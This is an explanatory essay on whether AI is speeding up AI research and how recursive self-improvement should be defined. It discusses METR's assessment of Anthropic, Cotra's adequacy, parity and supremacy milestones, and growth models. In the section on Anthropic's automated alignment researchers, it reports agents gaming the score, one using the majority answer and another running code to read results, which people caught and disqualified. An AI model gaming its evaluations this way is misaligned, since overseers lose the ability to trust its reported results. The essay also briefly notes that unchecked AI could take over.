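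Speeding up code is a task with a clear score. To test judgement on open-ended problems, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude, for example to find out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

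It is easier to beat researchers at moments chosen because the researchers went wrong than to beat them in general. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If strong and weak moves were equally common, which nobody has measured, the models' scores of 64 per cent on the weak moves and 20 per cent on the strong ones would average 42 per cent. So the models' judgement was improving, but the test gives no reason to think it was better than the researchers'.

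In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This comes closer to measuring who is doing the research than any count of code does. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, deciding what counts as "led" takes judgement, and people supervised all of the work.

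### What people believe about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up and have its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

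A randomised trial by METR (2025) gives good reason to distrust such estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took them 19 per cent longer with AI.

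METR also gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Someone who watches an assistant produce working code in a minute may not count the half hour they then spend cleaning it up.

The trial's estimate of the size of the effect is now out of date, because the developers were using tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took only 4 per cent less time, and the margin of error again included no saving at all. The study design had also become less reliable. METR (2026) found that many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks on which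 they most wanted its help. This probably made AI look less useful than it was.

The first trial still shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated uplift of 4 times would fall to about 2.7 times. Their error might be larger or smaller, but an error of that size would still leave a large uplift.

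People also mean different things by "more productive". In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but raising the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. This gap makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. The surveys vary in quality too. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about risk, and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

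### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic believed that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because models were getting close to the top of its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

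On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is unusual because outsiders seldom see a laboratory's internal figures. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff members and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

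METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

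That interval covers only statistical error, and the choice of method matters at least as much. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later climb, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

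The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in the rate. The unreleased models make that view hard to defend, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier 1.7 to 1.9. But part of the effect could still be a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. A jump matters less for RSI because a laboratory can get one by training a larger model.

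### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability, found strong evidence of it in three, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with reasoning models, and these models would have sped up progress even if no researcher had ever used a coding assistant.

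METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the pickup in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would be supplying 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

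This number is the weakest in the assessment and the one that matters most here. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. METR may have had some good reasons that it wasn't allowed to publish. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

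That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders can't check the central conclusion as a result. METR acknowledged this and added that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not settle the question.

Some other details affect how much to trust the result. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use its models for free in the analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague with no such conflict checked that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

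The evaluators' expectations alone don't explain the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR gives reasons why the true figure could be higher or lower than two. Anthropic might be closer to automating its research than the benchmarks suggest, especially because models now score near the maximum on many of them. But the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but Globaia reports that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

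Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. Log-perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. In November 2026 METR examined newly published figures from OpenAI and found that log-perplexity had been falling several times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR wanted more data before deciding how to interpret this, and the figures alone don't show how much of the change came from AI doing research.

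### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has made capability progress much faster, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If compute used to supply only a third, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share in it.

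Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour $L$ and experimental compute $C$ matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress $R$ is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$. With $C$ unchanged, doubling $R$ requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they now do faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps ten, as if researchers had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelve.

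The agreement between the two numbers deserves less weight because the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it is sensitive to the assumptions. If labour accounted for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, tripling the rate would take about five times the labour instead of nine.

A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with the earlier coding example, because it implies that AI speeds up almost everything researchers do, including deciding what to try. Yet METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The two findings don't contradict each other, because AI could speed up researchers' work without being able to do it alone. But it would be less surprising if the true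 uplift were well below tenfold and something else explained part of the acceleration.

### Is it RSI yet?

Altman considers this sort of work already an early form of RSI, and Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, takes a similar view. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, disagrees, arguing that using AI tools to do AI research isn't enough to count as RSI.

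Toner's position is appealing because if any helpful tool counted, RSI would be at least as old as the self-hosting compiler, and the term wouldn't help identify what has changed. People at Anthropic also still direct the research.

A coding assistant that never improved could give a laboratory only a one-off gain in speed, like a compiler that compiles itself. Even the basic definition of RSI requires newer models to be better than older ones at helping to build their successors.

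Coding assistants are probably becoming more useful to engineers. In METR's survey, respondents put the value AI added to their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Estimates by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 times in March 2026 to about 12 times in the autumn. These are all self-estimates, and the 2025 figure is from memory, but people who overrate their tools by a similar amount each time could still be right that the tools have improved. METR's two trials are better evidence of improvement. Developers from the same group were 19 per cent slower with AI in the first trial and about 18 per cent faster in the second. The second trial had serious flaws, and these developers weren't training AI models, but much of the work at an AI laboratory is also programming.

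The answer depends on what counts as the improver. An engineer who uses a coding assistant to finish a task sooner is doing ordinary AI-assisted work, and so is a team of engineers. But Anthropic as a whole, its people and models together, seems to have become faster at producing better models, largely because its models are better. If METR is right about the cause, this is a modest form of RSI in the basic sense. People who reserve the term for AI that does the research without humans can accept all of METR's findings and still say that RSI hasn't started.

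A version of Yudkowsky's Intel test could provide much stronger evidence about the cause, and it would work at least as well at an AI laboratory. Anthropic could give some teams last year's model and comparable teams this year's, with the same computing power, for a few months, and measure how much each team adds to the next model. The main difficulty might be finding researchers willing to use the older model.

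## Must humans be out of the loop?

At Anthropic, people and models together seem to be getting faster at building better models. Many writers wouldn't call that recursive self-improvement (RSI), because people still do too much of the work. They would use the term only once AI could do AI research without people.

Requiring humans to be out of the loop is a less simple test than it sounds, because research that could barely continue without people is very different from research that people only slow down. In one forecast, the two are about three years apart.

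### What the strict definitions ask for

In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Because this definition requires only the capability, a laboratory could have such a system and still employ people to watch it, as Favaro and Clark expect. In their sketch of full RSI, people put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

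Richard Socher, who launched Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded, describes a process rather than a capability. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, he says AI would automatically handle the whole research process, from coming up with ideas to carrying them out and validating them. If people still check the ideas, the process isn't automatic, even if AI could have checked them. Socher's description doesn't specify who chooses the research questions.

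Helen Toner says in the same article that the classic definition of RSI "is really that there are no humans needed". By this standard, a laboratory with human researchers could still qualify, as long as the research would continue without them.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses a softer definition, in which full RSI means AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance". In August 2026 Axios judged that the industry hadn't reached that point, partly because people still selected the research goals. "Minimal" is hard to apply because a person might choose a goal in one sentence, and everything else might depend on that choice.

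### What would happen if the people left?

Cotra proposed a more precise way to ask whether AI needs people in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. Her test is how much an industry's output would fall if all the people were removed. Farm output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle in the fields. Removing the machines instead might cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

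For AI research, let $T$ be a laboratory's rate of progress with people and AI together, $H$ its rate with people alone, and $A$ its rate with AI alone. Cotra's three milestones are then:

- Adequacy: $A > 0$. Without people, research continues at some pace, however slow.
- Parity: $A > H$. Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: $A > T$. Research would go faster without the people.

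Cotra earlier defined "full automation" as the point when losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent, or $A > 0.75\,T$. She places this somewhat beyond parity.

Here is an invented laboratory at five stages, with progress measured in points a year on a capability scale. For simplicity, its people alone always manage 50 points a year.

| Stage | Together ($T$) | People alone ($H$) | AI alone ($A$) | Effect of losing the people | Effect of losing the AI |
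|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 50 | 0 | −100% | −50% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 50 | 2 | −98% | −58% |
| Parity | 200 | 50 | 60 | −70% | −75% |
| Full automation | 400 | 50 | 320 | −20% | −88% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 | +5% | −95% |

Before adequacy, AI doubles the laboratory's speed, but the laboratory would make no progress without people. At adequacy, the AI could carry on alone, but it would take 60 years to do what the laboratory now does in one. At parity, the AI contributes more than the people, but the laboratory would still lose 70 per cent of its progress without them.

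Supremacy means that human involvement hinders the work. Cotra compares it to chess, where a person paired with a computer can draw against another computer only by deferring to their own computer on every move. In a laboratory, the AI might lose time explaining its work to people and waiting for their decisions.

When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI hadn't reached adequacy in AI research. If teams of agents replaced all the researchers and engineers, she expected the agents to get "catastrophically stuck" and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because agents could already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another. She thought tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might push research forward a little over years. Doris Xin, who founded the AI company Disarray, goes further in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saying that with infinite computing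 power and time "we are already there".

Cotra expected adequacy in the next couple of years and thought parity might follow a couple of years later. She thought supremacy would take only one more year, because at parity there would in effect be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median date for research parity as early 2030 and its own as early 2031. Both forecasts predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the forecasters might now choose earlier dates.

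Toner's "no humans needed" could mean adequacy, where research would continue without people, or supremacy, where people would add nothing to it. Two people who accept Toner's definition and Cotra's forecast could still place the start of RSI about three years apart if they read the phrase differently.

### Needed for what?

All this concerns only research. A laboratory also needs chips, electricity and buildings, which other people supply, so Cotra applies the same three milestones separately to AI production, which includes everything from power plants to chip factories. Cotra expects production to reach them later than research.

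In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, debate when AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Most definitions of RSI don't require AI to be this self-sufficient. Favaro and Clark's, for example, mentions only designing and developing a successor.

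Lee's argument about unwritten knowledge does apply to research, however. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know has never been written down. The same could be true of an AI laboratory, where a researcher may know that a certain kind of training run tends to fail but not have recorded why. Cotra replies that companies have a commercial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could start badly and learn by trial and error. If so, a laboratory that lost its people might slow down sharply and then recover, so its result on the removal test would depend on how long one waited.

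### AI that could work alone and AI that does

The removal test measures what AI could do, but laboratories are unlikely to run it. Cotra points out that nobody would hand over research to barely adequate AI systems, because the research would slow drastically. AI could therefore pass the adequacy threshold without anybody noticing.

People might stay in the loop even after the research no longer needs them, because the law requires it, customers want it or people fear losing control. On the fear of losing control, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything would slow progress, but not doing so would give the AI systems the power to take over.

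At the supremacy stage, the invented laboratory loses only 5 per cent of its speed by keeping its people. But if its managers insisted on reviewing every result, and its reviewers could get through only 300 points' worth of work a year, it would lose more than two thirds of the 1,050 points it could have had. Favaro and Clark would say this laboratory had achieved RSI, because its AI could build a successor alone. It would not meet Socher's description, because people would still do the validation.

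How the laboratory works now matters more for predicting next year's progress, because its reviewers set the pace. But what the AI could do without review matters more for judging the risk of a sudden acceleration. If a competitor caught up, the managers could drop the reviews in an afternoon, and progress could more than triple without any new invention.

An AI that works without people for a while hasn't shown that it could do so indefinitely. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days with nobody reviewing its changes, but it couldn't have designed the next program.

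### Nine copies of Claude and one research problem

The best-known attempt to let AI run a whole research project is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It studied how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. To simulate this, a small, weak model teaches a larger, stronger one. If the student only copies the teacher, it does no better than the teacher. Ideally, it would do as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

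The experiment measures success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60 and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 per cent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results, and a server that scored its ideas. They proposed methods, ran the experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. They recovered 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

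The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the researchers were tuning four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had the researchers' code to start from. Their 800 hours of work is far more than two people can do in a week, although it cost only $22 an hour.

The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 per cent on coding. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

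Humans contributed more than Favaro and Clark suggest when they write that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". People chose a problem with a single computable score, which Anthropic admits is unusual in this field. They built the datasets and removed patterns that would have given away the answers. They also gave each agent a different vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools. Without those hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

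People also had to catch the agents cheating. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer every time. On a task of judging whether code was correct, an agent realised it could run the code and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Without these checks, the agents could have reported excellent scores for methods that did not address the problem.

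The experiment automated most of what Socher lists, but only for one problem, and people still did part of the validation. It doesn't meet Favaro and Clark's definition, because the agents weren't building a successor, and they were no better at research afterwards. They also had almost nothing left to do once they reached 97 per cent, and somebody had to give them another problem.

Anthropic is more hopeful about the part of research that people usually consider their own. Today's models have less "taste", an instinct for which ideas will work, than experienced researchers do. But agents that can run experiments cheaply may find good ideas just by trying many. That seems plausible where a computer can score each attempt in a couple of hours, and much less so where each attempt is expensive.

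### A month of ten-word messages

In the second case, which ran for much longer, Wang, Yuan and colleagues entered a competition to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down the activity of particular genes (*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, 2026). The system ran 4,550 experiments between September 18 and October 22, 2026. The organisers would score only two entries a day, so most of the experiments had to rely on a home-made substitute for the official score.

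It had two layers. One ran teams of agents that invented and tested prediction methods. The other used Claude Opus 5 to start those teams, repair failures, maintain the substitute score and talk to a human researcher. The researcher and the software's developers could change both layers, but the language models themselves didn't learn during the campaign.

The team's official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which moved it from 608th to 123rd place out of 1,458. In the final test, on new cells, it placed 102nd out of 807. Wang and colleagues found that most of the large gains came after somebody improved the process for making improvements, for example by repairing the substitute score, rather than after a new kind of model. The substitute's correlation with the official score was 0.24 at first and 0.88 in a later version.

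The most valuable human contribution came when the researcher noticed that one of the six measures averaged in the official score had been zero in every entry. This measure gave no credit until the error fell below a threshold, so the agents had no feedback on whether they were getting closer and no reason to work on it. After the researcher pointed this out, the system began tracking the raw error as well, and the largest gain of the campaign followed.

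The researcher sent 178 steering messages, with a median length of ten words. Some instructions, such as never submitting an entry without permission, had to be given only once because the system could write them down as rules and follow them. The researcher had to keep repeating judgements about how to use time and computing power. For example, the researcher asked the system 14 times to use idle chips, including four times after it had built a tool for doing so. Each hundredth of a point of improvement took about 11.5 steering messages early on and about 19 by the end. Later gains were harder to find, which explains part of the increase, but the system clearly wasn't learning to work without the researcher.

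People also slowed progress. Every entry still needed the researcher's approval, so in the second week the team went seven days without a new best and received only one official result. After the researcher told the system to always use both daily entries, new bests came almost every day, although a major software update arrived at the same time and probably helped.

Nobody ran this project without people, so how it would do on Cotra's tests is partly guesswork. The longest gap between human messages was about 21 hours, during which the agents put together an entry that set a new best. Without people, the work would apparently have gone well for a day, but over a month the agents might have kept ignoring the measure stuck at zero.

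Losing the AI would probably have hurt the project more than losing the people. The team had little experience in modelling cells, and one researcher probably could not have run thousands of experiments in 34 days. AI may therefore already have been past parity on this project, even though people remained very useful. But the result depends heavily on who the people are. A team of experts in cell biology would have lost less without the AI, and Cotra's milestones for AI research refer to the staff of the leading laboratory, who are among the best in the world.

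Wang and colleagues call this "human-steered recursive improvement". The name is fair if the improver is the whole team of people and software. It would not satisfy Toner, since the campaign's biggest gain depended on a person.

### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to doubt that there will be a clear moment when people stop being needed. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at self-improvement, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it. Likewise, an AI that helps research only slightly should come before one that makes it twice as fast, and that one before an AI that makes it ten times faster. Developers are unlikely to skip the mediocre version, because many of them are competing and even that version would be worth having.

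Christiano argued against the idea of a sudden jump, in which an AI that had contributed little to its own development passes some threshold and quickly overtakes everyone. He expected growth to keep accelerating, but with each stage preparing for the next.

If he is right, the invented laboratory would pass through every value between the rows of the table, and picking one of them as the start of RSI would be somewhat arbitrary. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, seems to mean something similar when he says in *RSI Is the New AGI* that "it's a continuum". But he thinks the continuum has a recognisable far end, adding that RSI as people usually describe it would be "a next level of acceleration" and that "we aren't quite there yet".

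Events so far mostly support Christiano. Over several years, coding assistants went from completing lines of code to doing whole tasks, and their contribution to AI research seems to have grown too. Toner is less sure that this will continue. She says many people pursuing RSI imagine "a pretty smooth ladder", but she expects handing over the whole research process to be harder than the steps before it. When programmers moved from machine code to compiled languages, they got further from the workings of the computer, but a person was still "running the show".

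Reaching adequacy can matter even if a graph of a laboratory's progress shows no jump when it happens. Before adequacy, the staff could stop the research by walking out, but afterwards it would continue unless somebody also turned off the computers.

Smooth changes can also bring very fast progress. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that once a laboratory has trained AI that can fully replace its employees, it can run enough copies to multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that these copies could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The workforce would grow much faster than the number of chips available for experiments. If labour and computing power mattered equally, as in one of Cotra's later estimates, 100,000 times the labour would still make algorithmic progress about 316 times as fast, though nobody has tested the formula behind this figure anywhere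 near that range.

### Very fast progress with people still there

Full replacement of humans matters less if most of the acceleration comes before it. In Patel's example, people still do the last 1 per cent of the work, which limits the speedup to a hundredfold. A commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies that limit to AI research. But even at half that limit, a laboratory would do fifty years of research in one year while still needing people for essential work.

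Favaro and Clark describe such a future and think the evidence suggests it is the most likely one. People would continue to set directions and judge results, while AI did the rest and the gains compounded. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This wouldn't count as RSI by their definition, however productive the company became. They argue that this future doesn't require Claude to develop good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it.

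Redwood Research makes a similar argument about engineering. Much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked extremely fast could speed it up a lot. AI systems could fill that role if their taste improved moderately. People would supply ideas and some of the judgement, and the AI could then do work alone that would take a person months. Redwood Research also explains why the gain might be smaller. AI does best on software tasks that it can check easily, and most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments or takes judgement to design and interpret.

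Companies also use these milestones to decide when to take extra precautions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In the invented laboratory, progress at parity is already four times as fast as people could manage alone, and removing the people would still cut that speed by 70 per cent. A company that took precautions only once its staff became unnecessary would therefore act too late.

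## Must the gains compound?

Whether a laboratory's progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the gains from one round make later gains larger or faster. Knowing whether its loop is closed or needs people isn't enough to predict this, since a laboratory full of human researchers could speed up every year while one run by AI alone could slow almost to a stop.

People usually express this by saying that the gains must "compound", a word that covers two widely separated thresholds. A system can be well past the lower one without ever reaching the higher one.

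### Three kinds of growth

Let $A$ be the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms, so that when $A$ doubles, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The simplest way to describe feedback is to let the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^E$$

The exponent $E$ is an elasticity, meaning that if $A$ is 1 per cent higher, improvement is about $E$ per cent faster. With $E = 0$, better algorithms don't speed up the search for more of them, and $A$ grows in a straight line. With $E = 1$, the rate of improvement is proportional to $A$, so $A$ compounds like reinvested interest.

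If $A$ starts at 1, the solution is $(1 + t/2)^2$ for $E = 0.5$, $e^t$ for $E = 1$, and $1/(1 - t/2)^2$ for $E = 1.5$.

| Time | $E = 0.5$ | $E = 1$ | $E = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With $E = 0.5$, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time, so each takes longer than the last. With $E = 1$, every doubling takes 0.69. With $E = 1.5$, the first three take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two units of time.

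When $E$ is below one, $A$ grows more slowly than an exponential but never stops growing. With $E = 0.5$, $A$ passes a million at about time 2,000, and each unit of time adds more than the one before (1.25, then 1.75, then 2.25). Yudkowsky's compiler, by contrast, could never get more than 25 per cent faster.

So gains can compound in the sense that each year adds more progress than the last, which requires only that $E$ is above zero. In a stronger sense, they compound when each doubling comes sooner than the last, which requires $E$ above one. If $E$ is between zero and one, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate falls. Clark's description of a "compounding speedup" at the AI laboratories fits either sense.

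### When each round takes time

The infinity in the table depends on every improvement feeding back instantly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University examines what happens without that assumption.

If each round of improvement takes one unit of time and adds $A^{1.5}$ to $A$, then $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740. At time 2 it is 4.8 instead of infinite. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the first round doubles $A$ and the fifth multiplies it by nearly ten. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so $A$ stays finite however large the gains are.

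For capabilities to reach infinity in a finite time, the length of each round would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would take less than two years in total, however many there were, while the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would grow without limit. Training a leading model takes months, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time per round arbitrarily close to zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting at some point before then, though perhaps only after AI had become enormously more capable.

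This matters for definitions because some economists define an intelligence explosion as infinite capability in finite time. By that standard, the sequence ending in 740 isn't an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the phrase for a less extreme acceleration, one that compresses years of advances into months or less. That seems closer to what most people worry about.

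### The loop through capabilities

The exponent $E$ combines several effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates them so that researchers can estimate each one.

In a standard economic model of research, progress depends on how many researchers there are and how far the technology has already come. Past progress can help, because ideas build on one another, or hurt, because the easy ideas are gone. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that this direct effect has an elasticity well below one. Those industries have needed more and more researchers just to keep growing at the same rate.

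AI adds another path. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is

$$E = d + pq,$$

where $d$ is the direct effect, $p$ is the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient, and $q$ is how much faster, in per cent, algorithms improve when models are 1 per cent more capable.

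With invented values of $d = 0.3$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the total is 0.7, and percentage growth falls over time. If models became twice as useful to researchers, so that $q$ was 1.6, the total would be 1.1. Neither path exceeds one alone, but together they do, so progress undergoes self-sustaining acceleration, speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power.

The condition about staff and computing power is easy to forget. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have doubled or tripled each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Progress can easily accelerate while inputs grow that fast, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration without that growth. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips, which creates another feedback loop. If the improver is the company and its finances, this loop counts too, although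 it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Why E can fall

The elasticities could change. AI might help with only part of the research, leaving the rest limited by people's judgement. Laboratories could also run short of data, or of computing power for training models, testing ideas or running AI researchers.

A METR experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives some evidence of such a limit. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing in a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is only a hint that more computing power for AI researchers may soon stop helping.

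There is less agreement about computing power for experiments. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still accelerate if AI researchers can make up for the shortage by thinking harder, but not if every new idea needs its own large test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates of how well thinking can replace computing power ranged from not at all to readily, depending on the version of their model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

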